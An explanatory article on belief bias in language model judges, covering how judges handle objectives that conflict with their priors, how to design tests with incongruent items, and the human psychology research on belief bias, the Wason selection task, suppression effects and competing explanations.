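# Belief Bias in Language Model Judges Given Unfamiliar or Counterintuitive Objectives

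## Language model judges and objectives that conflict with what they expect

A language model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, rank or accept outputs against a stated objective. The outputs mostly come from other language models and range from one-line answers to essays, code and the full record of a long task. The objective defines what the judge should reward, and may be a plain instruction ("pick the clearer answer"), a single criterion, a list of criteria, or an answer for the judge to treat as correct.

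A judge's objective usually matches its own expectations, because people usually want true answers, clear prose and working code, and models trained on human text and ratings already favour those. The two conflict when, for example, the judge is asked to grade against an answer key that contradicts what it learned in training, or to score how well an essay defends a claim the judge treats as false. The judge may then apply the objective or fall back on what it would have favoured anyway.

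### Uses and formats

Researchers adopted language model judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics mainly count the words that an output shares with a reference text, which works badly for open-ended writing. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, soon relied on judges wherever no program could check the answer.

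The second large use of language model judges is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A program can compute the reward for a maths problem with a known answer, but not for medical advice or a research report. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how rewards built from written criteria extend the method to such tasks. In the procedure set out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge checks each response against each criterion, and a weighted rule combines the results into one number. The trained model can therefore pick up the judge's habits. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the choice of judge meaningfully affects the trained model even when the criteria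 stay fixed, though that could reflect differences in the judges' skill as much as in what they favour.

Language model judges also grade agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code, searching files or querying databases. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounded but Not Immune* that people can't grade this work by hand because the records of what agents did are too numerous, too long and too complex, and often only a domain expert can understand them. The judge receives the whole record, and often has its own tools to run the tests or open the database.

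Whatever the use, the request for a verdict usually takes one of four forms.

- **Single score.** The judge sees one output and gives it a number. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requests a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.
- **Pairwise choice.** The judge sees two outputs and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Zheng and colleagues note the trade-off with single scores: the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, but absolute scores are likely to shift more when the judge model changes.
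- **Comparison with a reference answer.** The judge also receives an answer to treat as correct, and marks the output against it. This helps most on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.
- **Rubric.** The judge works through a list of criteria, often with weights or score levels. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example about a patient whose blood pressure medicine has not worked. The response passes one criterion only if it names a standard second-line class of drug and a correct starting dose.

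These forms can be combined, and all of them assume a judge that reads its objective in the prompt. A reward model, whose scores are used to train another model, usually learns a scoring function from examples of preferred and rejected answers instead. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that the training data then determine the model's criteria. People use prompted judges for new tasks because they can change the objective at any time by rewriting the prompt, which they can't do with such a reward model.

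### What a judge brings to the task

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole process as one line:

$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the material to evaluate, *C* is the context (the instructions and anything else in the prompt), and ⊕ joins the two into one input. *P* with its subscript is the probability function that the model's weights define over possible continuations, and *E* is the resulting evaluation, which can be a score, a choice or a label. The objective is part of *C*, but the evaluation also depends on *P*, which reflects everything the model learned in training. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the evaluation will follow the objective when the objective conflicts with what the model learned.

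The judge's *prior* is what it takes to be true, good or normal before it reads the objective. It can concern quite different things.

The obvious example of a judge's priors is the factual knowledge stored in its weights, which researchers call parametric knowledge to distinguish it from what the prompt contains. A judge may also have priors about values and contested claims. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) study these priors in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* by instructing judges to rate an argument's rhetoric and ignore its position.

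A judge's expectations about what good work looks like are a vaguer kind of prior. For writing, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models prefer eloquent answers to more accurate ones. For code, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that judges over-reward idiomatic naming, clean structure and descriptive comments. One judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used, while a human expert gave it 1. Cases like this are hard to interpret because the judge may lack the skill to see the defect, which would leave only its preference for tidy code to determine the score.

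Finally, an objective can conflict with a convention, such as the assumption that 5 is the best mark on a five-point scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes an ordinary rubric and changes "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent" without changing the criteria. A judge that follows the wording should now give a 1 to a response that earned a 5 before. Subtracting the new score from 6 puts both scores on the same scale, where they should match. This is about as mild as a conflict between objective and prior gets, because hardly anyone cares which end of a scale is the good one.

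### Counterintuitive and unfamiliar objectives

An objective can be hard for a judge in two ways that are easy to confuse. A *counterintuitive* objective calls for the opposite of what the judge's prior favours. Suppose a teacher wants bad summaries for a classroom exercise, and tells a judge to give the top mark to the summary that most thoroughly misses the point of the article. The instruction is simple, and any judge that can recognise a good summary has the skill to follow it, because it only has to reverse its usual preference.

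An objective is *unfamiliar* if the judge has had little or no training on it, whether or not it conflicts with the judge's priors. For example, a laboratory might label its soil samples with a private code and want a judge to accept only the labels that follow it. The judge has had no training on this code, but the code does not conflict with its priors.

Counterintuitive and unfamiliar objectives should produce different errors. With a counterintuitive objective, a judge that falls back on its prior errs in a predictable direction, so a researcher can say beforehand which verdicts will be wrong. With an unfamiliar one, the errors may have no such direction, because the judge may guess or apply the nearest standard it knows, perhaps marking the soil labels for neatness. Some objectives are both unfamiliar and counterintuitive. For example, a private code in which "clean" means contaminated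 would be new to the judge and would also contradict the word's ordinary meaning. A test that uses only objectives of this kind can't tell the two difficulties apart.

### Belief bias, from arguments to outputs

Psychologists have studied a human version of this problem for decades, mostly with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises lead to a conclusion. For example:

> Every animal with wings can fly.
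> Penguins are animals with wings.
> Therefore, penguins can fly.

The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were true. But the first premise is false, and so is the conclusion, so many people want to reject the argument. This mistake is an example of *belief bias*, which means judging an argument by whether its content is believable when the task is to judge something else. People also accept bad arguments when they like the conclusions.

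Reference-based grading closely resembles judging an argument, with the reference as the premises and the candidate's answer as the conclusion. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) take questions from existing quiz datasets and replace the reference answer with a different one. In one example, the original answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon and the replacement is another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. If a candidate answers "Jens Lehmann", the judge should mark the answer correct, because its task is to decide whether the answer agrees with the reference. A judge that marks it wrong because Buffon is the true answer makes the same mistake as a person who rejects the penguin argument.

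The parallel is loose because logic determines whether a syllogism is valid, whereas only the instruction determines what a judge should count as correct. A judge that treats "correct" as "true" has arguably misinterpreted its task rather than failed at it, and this might help a user whose answer key contains a typing error. Still, there are ordinary reasons to want a judge to follow the reference. Lee and colleagues mention that facts change after a model's training ends, that accepted answers differ between regions, and that some datasets contain deliberately false answers. In the first case, the reference is right and the judge's information is out of date.

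### Why only the conflicts are informative

In any task where a judge accepts or rejects an output, the objective requires one verdict and the judge's prior favours either the same verdict or the other, so there are four combinations. The goalkeeper question can provide an example of each, assuming the judge believes Buffon is the true answer.

| | Prior favours accepting | Prior favours rejecting |
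|---|---|---|
| Objective requires accepting | Congruent: reference Buffon, candidate Buffon | Incongruent: reference Lehmann, candidate Lehmann |
| Objective requires rejecting | Incongruent: reference Lehmann, candidate Buffon | Congruent: reference Buffon, candidate Lehmann |

An item is *congruent* if the objective and the prior give the same verdict, and *incongruent* if they give opposite verdicts. A correct verdict on a congruent item provides almost no evidence of how the judge reached it, because the judge might have carefully compared the answer with the reference or ignored the reference and answered from memory. Only verdicts on incongruent items show whether the judge followed the objective or the prior.

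A little arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Let *c* be the share of congruent items in a test, and let *w* be the share of incongruent items on which the judge follows the objective. If the judge makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is

$$c + (1 - c)\,w$$

If 95% of the items are congruent, a judge that never follows the objective against its prior still scores 95%, only five points below a perfect judge. A few ordinary errors could obscure that difference.

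To check a judge, users typically report how well its scores correlate with some reference measure, according to *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026). If the test items come from everyday tasks, where good answers are also true and well written, most of the items are presumably congruent. High agreement on them is evidence that the judge will do well on similar items, but very weak evidence of how it will do on an objective that departs from them.

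A test should include both kinds of incongruent item, those the objective requires the judge to accept and those it requires the judge to reject. A judge with a strong *response bias*, a general readiness to give one verdict, might accept nearly everything and so appear to follow the objective perfectly on the first kind. Its errors on the second kind would reveal the bias. A test should also measure each judge's prior instead of assuming it, because an item that is incongruent for one model may be congruent for another, or may concern something on which the model has no prior at all. Lee and colleagues addressed this by keeping only replacement answers that all thirteen of their judge models had identified as incorrect.

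### Neighbouring biases, and the word "belief"

Researchers have catalogued many other faults in judges, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) names the three best known. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, such as first. Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Self-preference bias is a preference for text the judge itself generated. All three can occur when the objective is ordinary, and none depends on whether the judge takes the content to be true or good.

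*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for bias by changing something that should make no difference, such as the length of an answer, and checking that the verdict stays the same. The usual test for a judge with a new objective does the reverse. The experimenter changes the meaning of the criterion, keeps the judged output fixed, and checks that the verdict changes when it should. How reliably it changes is the judge's *criterion sensitivity*. A judge could pass the first kind of test and fail the second because its verdict doesn't respond to either kind of change.

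Researchers use "confirmation bias" for nearly opposite things. *BiasScope* (2026) uses it for a judge that favours an answer because it fits the judge's existing knowledge, which is close to belief bias. Brown and colleagues use it for a judge that defers to a false note in its prompt despite contrary evidence it has collected itself. That judge relies too much on its prompt, whereas a judge with belief bias relies on it too little, though the same model could well do both.

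"Belief" here means a measurable disposition. A model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it gives that answer when asked in various wordings and tends to mark other answers wrong. None of the experiments on judges settles whether anything in the model resembles human conviction.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The human experiments provide the two-by-two design and worked-out explanations for belief bias, but they can't show that a language model with the same pattern of errors makes them for the same reason. Giving models the same syllogisms is closer to studying language model judges, and logic determines which responses are mistakes, but checking a syllogism is a different task from grading.

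Experiments with replaced reference answers do involve grading, and the task is so easy that lack of skill is unlikely to explain a failure, but they cover only facts. Work on persuasion and essays, like that of Zahraei and colleagues, covers values and contested opinions, but its standard is less certain because no answer key fixes how persuasive an argument is. Bagaria and colleagues reverse criteria in medical rubrics while keeping the output the same, which measures criterion sensitivity directly. A judge may fail that test because its prior is strong or because it misread a negation, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. Tests with unfamiliar criteria can measure how well judges apply a standard that nothing in their training opposes. Researchers need that comparison before they attribute every failure to the prior.

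All of these observe behaviour from outside. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it reaches a verdict, and alter that activity, the prompt or the training to see whether the verdict changes. These interventions are the best available way to tell whether the model failed to register the objective or registered it but followed its prior expectations instead.

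## How belief affects human judgments of arguments and rules

Psychologists reported belief bias as early as the 1920s, but many early experiments were hard to interpret. Some used badly worded problems, and others had people rate an argument's believability and its validity in the same session, so one judgment could influence the other. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reported three experiments that avoided these problems, and most later research uses their design.

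### Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions

Each participant judged both valid and invalid syllogisms, some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. One set concerned cigarettes. In slightly simplified wording, it was:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
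| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

In the valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion, nothing addictive is cheap, so the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive. The conclusion follows, though hardly anyone believes it. The invalid argument with the believable conclusion has the same premises, but they allow for every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. The conclusion would then be false, so it doesn't follow from the premises. These are the two incongruent cases, where the argument's validity conflicts with the conclusion's believability.

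Other people had rated the conclusions beforehand on a scale from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable). The believable ones scored near the top, while the unbelievable ones averaged only about one point below the midpoint, so they were doubtful rather than absurd.

To make the task feel less artificial, the researchers placed most of the syllogisms inside passages of about 80 words, written like news articles. One passage stated that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are. Participants had to say whether it followed that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs, which it doesn't. The instructions told them to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. All the participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England. They accepted the conclusions at these rates:

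| | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| Weighted average | 120 | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

Later authors usually quote the bottom row, which weights the three experiments by their number of participants. The effect of logic is the difference between the average acceptance of valid and of invalid arguments, and the effect of belief is the same difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions:

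$$\text{logic} = \frac{89+56}{2} - \frac{71+10}{2} = 32$$

$$\text{belief} = \frac{89+71}{2} - \frac{56+10}{2} = 47$$

Participants paid some attention to logic, but whether they believed the conclusion made a bigger difference. They were right about 90% of the time when logic and belief favored the same answer, but only about 42% of the time when the two conflicted, which is worse than chance.

The two effects also interact:

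$$\text{interaction} = (89-71) - (56-10) = -28$$

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 46 points when the conclusion was unbelievable but by only 18 points when it was believable. They were especially prone to accept an invalid argument when they already believed its conclusion. Theorists dispute whether people reasoned less well about believable conclusions or were just readier to accept them.

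The exact sizes of the two effects depend on the experiment. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the calculation with Experiment 1, whose rates give an effect of 65 points for belief and 19 for logic. That experiment had only 24 participants, so the average is a better guide. But the average also comes from one set of materials, and more absurd conclusions or easier arguments could well change the relative sizes of the effects.

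### Checks on the 1983 result

Evans and colleagues tested several alternative explanations, including that the news-style passages distracted people from the logic and that having to explain their answers changed what they said. In Experiment 2, one group received only the premises and another gave no explanations. Both groups showed the same pattern as the other participants.

Participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions even when the instructions made clear that the question was about logic. In Experiment 3, the researchers told them to use the information given "and this information only", and to say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. They repeated the second point at the end of the instructions. Participants still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, almost exactly the rate in Experiment 2.

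Everyone in Experiment 3 judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, built on different logical patterns. Of the 16 people who accepted one, 9 accepted the other, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first. A person's answer to one argument therefore barely predicted their answer to the other. This suggests that logic and belief both influenced most people, rather than the group being a mix of logical people and people who always followed their beliefs.

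Some participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers noted whether they mentioned the premises or the conclusion first. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, people who talked only about the conclusion wrongly rejected it 70% of the time, compared with 30% for people who started from the premises. But on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, people who started from the premises still wrongly accepted the conclusion 54% of the time.

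Many later experiments have also found belief bias. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) tested 157 people, who were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. *Necessity, possibility and belief* (Evans, Handley and Harper) added neutral conclusions for comparison and found a marked tendency to reject unbelievable ones. Without that comparison, the 1983 design can't show whether people accept believable conclusions too readily or reject unbelievable ones too readily.

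The largest reanalysis, by Trippas and colleagues, combined 22 datasets from 993 people. Overall, believability did not change how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, though it seemed to for some individuals. This casts doubt on the usual reading of the interaction, but not on the basic finding that people accept more arguments when they believe the conclusions.

### The Wason selection task

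Subject matter can also improve people's answers. Psychologists use the term *content effect* for any change in how well people reason that comes from the subject matter while the logical form stays the same. Belief bias is one example, and another comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966.

In a common version, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and participants must turn over only the cards needed to find out whether the rule is true.

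- **A** needs turning, because an odd number on the back would break the rule.
- **K** can stay where it is, because the rule doesn't mention consonants.
- **4** can stay too. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, and a consonant wouldn't break it.
- **7** needs turning, because a vowel on the back would break the rule.

The right answer is therefore A and 7. Usually no more than about one person in ten gets it. Most choose A alone or A and 4, so they miss the 7, which could prove the rule false.

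Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) asked people to imagine that they were police officers looking for under-age drinkers. In the version that Psychology Wiki describes, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. Each card represents a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the visible sides show beer, coke, 25 and 16. The beer and 16 cards need turning, because the beer drinker might be too young and the 16-year-old might be drinking alcohol. The other two cards don't, because anyone may drink coke and a 25-year-old may drink anything. The beer card corresponds to the A and the 16 to the 7, but this time 75% of people chose correctly, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

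One early idea was that people do better when the subject is familiar. *Psychology Classics*, a history of the task by Psychology in Action, describes a 1972 experiment in which British participants had to check a rule about the postage on sealed and unsealed envelopes. British post charged less for unsealed letters, and researchers thought that this familiarity helped. Griggs and Cox then gave Americans the postage problem and an earlier one about travel, and could not reproduce the benefit of either, so everyday wording is evidently not enough by itself.

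In the 1980s, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a more specific theory, that people have learned general patterns for dealing with permission, which they called *pragmatic reasoning schemas*. If an action requires a condition, anyone who takes the action must meet the condition, and anyone who doesn't meet it must not take the action. A person who recognises the drinking rule as a permission can use this pattern to pick the right cards without working out the logic. In support of this, they found that people unfamiliar with the postage rule did better when told a reason for it.

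Leda Cosmides argued more narrowly that people are good at checking *social contracts*, in which someone must meet a requirement to receive a benefit, because humans evolved to notice cheats. Her strongest evidence came from reversing the rule. Suppose the rule is "If you meet the requirement, you get the benefit". Only someone who meets the requirement and doesn't get the benefit breaks this rule, so the cards to check are the person who met the requirement and the person who didn't get the benefit. Most people instead checked the person who got the benefit and the person who hadn't met the requirement. They were looking for cheats, although the rule as worded did not forbid cheating.

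The main objection to Cosmides's social contract theory is that people also do well with safety rules, such as a rule that anyone who cleans up spilt blood must wear gloves. Nobody gains an unfair benefit by leaving the gloves off, so the wider idea of permission seems to fit better. Defenders of the theory reply that people have a separate ability to deal with hazards. The disagreement has never been fully settled. The comparison with the abstract puzzle is also imperfect, because the abstract puzzle asks whether a rule is true, while the social version asks who is breaking it, which may be an easier question.

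Both theories agree that a correct answer about under-age drinkers is poor evidence of a general ability to apply "if" rules. With the switched rule, the wording and people's usual way of enforcing such rules called for different cards, and most people followed their usual way. Testing them only on the drinking problem would not have revealed this.

### Everyday conditionals and counterexamples

Psychologists also study simpler arguments that begin with a conditional, a statement of the form "if this, then that", such as "If it was raining, Alicia got wet". Someone might draw four simple inferences from this conditional, each combining it with one further fact.

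| Inference | Further fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It was raining | Alicia got wet | Yes |
| Modus tollens | Alicia did not get wet | It was not raining | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | Alicia got wet | It was raining | No |
| Denying the antecedent | It was not raining | Alicia did not get wet | No |

When people have no prior beliefs about the content, 89% to 100% accept modus ponens and 41% to 81% accept modus tollens, depending on the study, according to a review that Cariani and Rips cite in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*. Modus ponens is so basic that some philosophers think anyone who rejects it doesn't understand the word "if".

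Ruth Byrne (1989) found that adding a premise can make people reject modus ponens. Her participants read that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Nearly everyone agreed that she would study late in the library. Other participants also read, "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library." Only 38% of them accepted the conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid, so psychologists call this the *suppression* of a valid inference. Cariani and Rips compiled six papers on the effect and found that typically about half of participants accepted modus ponens after such a premise was added.

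The effect of an extra premise depends on its content. When the argument about Alicia also includes "If she fell into the pond, Alicia got wet", people still accept modus ponens almost as often as before, even though this premise has the same logical form as the statement about the library. A closed library would prevent the woman from studying there, whereas falling into a pond is just another way of getting wet.

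For the two invalid inferences, the pattern tends to reverse. The pond reminds people that Alicia could have got wet without any rain, so fewer of them conclude that it was raining. Thinking about the real world makes their answers more logical here. Fewer experiments have tested these inferences, so this part of the pattern is less certain.

People can also think of counterexamples themselves. Denise Cummins and colleagues (1991) compared conditionals for which this is easy or hard. Most people can think of several reasons why a plant might fail to grow after someone fertilises it, but hardly any why a person might jump into a swimming pool and stay dry. People are less willing to accept modus ponens and modus tollens when they can think of many counterexamples, and less willing to accept the invalid inferences when they can think of many other causes of the same effect. Cariani and Rips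 note that experiments of this kind give more variable results than those that state the extra premise.

*Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that the effect extends beyond causes and everyday events to mathematics. The rule "if two numbers are even, their sum is even" shows how this might work. Someone who remembers that 3 + 5 = 8 won't conclude from an even sum that both numbers were even.

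It's debatable whether the people in Byrne's experiment made a mistake. In ordinary conversation, mentioning that the library might close gives a reason to doubt the original statement. Cariani and Rips argue that people first take the statement to cover only normal situations, and that the new premise brings in situations where the statement fails. Neth and Beller (1999), in *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*, replicated the effect and found that participants could express their background knowledge in formally correct wording. The participants seem to have reasoned sensibly from more premises than the experimenter intended.

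Still, Cariani and Rips find suppression even when participants are told to judge only whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are. They may have good reason to doubt a premise, but those instructions require them to set that doubt aside.

### People judging the quality of evidence

The closest human parallel to a judge scoring essays or research reports is probably a 1979 experiment on the death penalty by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its procedure and results in detail and report their own replication.

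Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 students at Stanford University and selected 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared different states. The researchers varied which method came with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain the ratings. After reading the methods and some criticisms of them, students rated how well each study was conducted, from −8 to 8.

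| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, supporters | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 1979, opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Replication, supporters | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Replication, opponents | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Each group gave higher marks to the study that agreed with it and also rated that study as more convincing. The replication used 118 people recruited online in 2014. They gave higher marks overall than the original participants, but the gaps between the two studies' marks were similar or somewhat larger.

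The 1979 paper is better known for a second claim, that people became more extreme in their views after reading the mixed evidence, but this has held up much less well. Guess and Coppock point out that the original design had no control group. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao also concluded, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), that polarisation does occur but is infrequent. So people may learn from a study even while they mark it down. This is somewhat reassuring about human beliefs, but less so about judges, because a judge is used only for its ratings.

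Expertise doesn't remove the bias. Jonathan Koehler (1993) sent descriptions of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, as Ersby (2013) recounts in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*. The versions had either careful or poor methods and either positive or negative results. Both groups of scientists rated experiments higher when the results agreed with their views. The bias was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant. Only 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, and those with the strongest opinions may have been the most likely to reply.

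Studies of less charged subjects have found similar results. In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 people said what they expected a study to find before they read about it, and they rated its methods more highly when it confirmed their expectation. For political subjects, *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined experiments that measured whether people judge information more favourably when it suits their side. The average correlation was 0.245, which corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation. It was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

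These effects are moderate, and people can still recognise quality. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* measured people's opinions on eight political claims and then had them rate an argument for each claim. They rated good arguments higher than ones that contradicted themselves or only appealed to an authority. They also rated arguments higher when they believed the claim, and the largest effect of belief was bigger than the largest effect of quality. Belief also had the larger effect on judgments of the 1983 syllogisms, but in both studies this result depends on how much the researchers made the arguments differ in quality.

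Edwards (1996) found that people spend longer examining arguments against their own view and judge them to be weaker. Someone who looks for faults only in arguments they disagree with will think those arguments have more faults, even if every fault they find is real.

Treating conflicting evidence this way can be reasonable. A physicist who reads that someone has built a perpetual motion machine should suspect a mistake even before finding one, because the laws of physics have far more evidence behind them than one report. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) shows that even people who evaluate evidence without bias can move further apart in their beliefs after reading the same mixed evidence. But this defence works better for judging whether a conclusion is true than for judging whether the methods were good. If two reports describe the same procedure for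 assigning people to groups, that procedure is equally good in both, whatever the results.

### Telling people to ignore their beliefs

Clearer instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it, according to *Debiasing by instruction* (1994). An experiment by Newstead and colleagues in 1992 had seemed to show that instructions worked when they stressed that a valid conclusion must necessarily follow from the premises. The 1994 paper describes three further experiments. In the first, participants received similar instructions and still showed belief bias. The second repeated the 1992 procedure exactly, and belief again affected the answers. The third used elaborate instructions that did not specifically mention logical necessity, and these reduced the bias.

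The wording of the instructions may matter more than their emphasis. Caravona, Macchi and colleagues, in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, observe that earlier attempts to reduce the bias often failed, and that the successful ones did not replicate. They subtly changed the instructions to communicate the purpose of the task better, and report a strong improvement in accuracy. If this result holds, part of the bias in earlier experiments came from participants who misunderstood what the experimenter wanted. Since earlier successes did not replicate, independent replications would be useful.

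People also find it hard to ignore logic when it is irrelevant. In the five experiments of *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction*, participants judged some conclusions by whether they were valid and others by whether they were believable. Belief interferes with judgments of validity, and here validity also interfered with judgments of believability.

Training can reduce belief bias, but its success may depend on how people give their answers. *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* describes two studies in which people learned the statistical principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and then evaluated everyday arguments. The training eliminated belief bias when people wrote justifications of how strong an argument was, but their beliefs still affected their ratings on a numerical scale.

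## Why people show belief bias: competing explanations

Most explanations of belief bias try to account for the interaction in the 1983 results, where validity affected people's answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. They differ mainly on whether people consult their beliefs before checking the logic, after checking it, or only when deciding how much evidence they need to accept a conclusion.

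An example that Trippas and colleagues take from earlier research helps to compare them:

> All flowers have petals.
> All roses have petals.
> Therefore, all roses are flowers.

The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, because the premises allow roses to be some other kind of thing with petals. The flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form with a false conclusion: all dogs have four legs, all cats have four legs, so all cats are dogs.

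### Selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity

One explanation that Evans and colleagues considered is *selective scrutiny*, in which people first judge whether a conclusion is believable. If it is, they accept it without checking the argument. If it isn't, they check whether it follows from the premises. They would therefore catch mistakes in arguments for unbelievable conclusions but miss them in arguments for believable ones.

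If people checked an argument's logic only when its conclusion was unbelievable, validity would make no difference to how often they accepted arguments with believable conclusions. This was true in the first 1983 experiment, where participants accepted 92% of these arguments whether they were valid or not. But in the other two experiments they accepted valid ones more often, by 20 and 24 percentage points. Selective scrutiny also implies that people go back to the premises more often after an unbelievable conclusion. When participants thought aloud, they mentioned the conclusion and then the premises on 31% of problems with unbelievable conclusions and 27% of those with believable ones. Evans and colleagues considered this difference too small to explain why validity mattered more when conclusions were unbelievable.

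According to the *misinterpreted necessity* account, people check the logic first. They accept a conclusion that the premises guarantee and reject one that the premises rule out. If the premises leave the question open, they should reject the argument, but they don't realise that a conclusion has to be more than possible, so they go by what they believe. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes this and selective scrutiny as the two main explanations of the interaction.

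Selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity make different predictions when a believable conclusion contradicts the premises. Suppose the premises were "No flowers have petals" and "All roses have petals", which together imply that no roses are flowers. Under selective scrutiny, people should still accept "all roses are flowers" because they never check the logic, whereas under misinterpreted necessity they should reject it.

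Misinterpreted necessity has most difficulty explaining the results for valid arguments. It implies that belief shouldn't matter when the premises guarantee the conclusion, yet participants in the 1983 experiments accepted valid arguments much less often when the conclusions were unbelievable. For the account to hold, they must have failed quite often to see that the conclusion was guaranteed. Evans and colleagues also suggested a less interesting cause of the interaction. Their unbelievable conclusions were only mildly doubtful, so believable conclusions may have encouraged acceptance more than unbelievable ones encouraged rejection. Their data could not separate this explanation from misinterpreted necessity.

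### Mental models

According to *mental-model theory*, people reason by imagining situations in which the premises are true. They first imagine one such situation and check whether the conclusion holds in it. If the conclusion holds and is believable, they accept it without looking further. If it holds but is unbelievable, they look for another situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

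In the roses argument, most people presumably start by imagining roses among other flowers. The conclusion holds in that picture, and nothing prompts them to try another. In the cats argument, they look further and soon think of four-legged animals that aren't dogs.

Unlike selective scrutiny, this theory holds that people reason at least a little about every argument, and that belief affects how long they continue. Belief should therefore cause the most errors when an argument allows several situations, and few when one situation settles it. Trippas, Handley and Verde found a similar pattern in *The SDT model of belief bias*, where believability affected how accurately people judged complex syllogisms but not simple ones.

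The theory has more trouble explaining how people judge valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. These arguments have no counterexamples, so people should accept them however long they search for one. In 1983, however, participants rejected 44% of them. Selective scrutiny has the same problem, as does the later *selective processing theory*, in which people look for support for a believable conclusion and for a counterexample to an unbelievable one. All three accounts require the further assumption that people sometimes reject a conclusion just because they don't believe it.

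### Fast and slow thinking

*Dual-process* theories center on that direct influence. A fast, automatic process produces an answer based on belief, while a slower, deliberate process works out the logic. When the two disagree, the final answer depends on whether the slow process finishes and overrides the fast one.

Dual-process theories imply that people in a hurry rely more on belief. Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes tested this in 2005 by giving one group a short deadline for each syllogism and letting another group take as long as they liked. The hurried group made more mistakes and showed more belief bias. The result supports dual-process theories, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations, because a deadline would also leave less time to check the premises or search for counterexamples.

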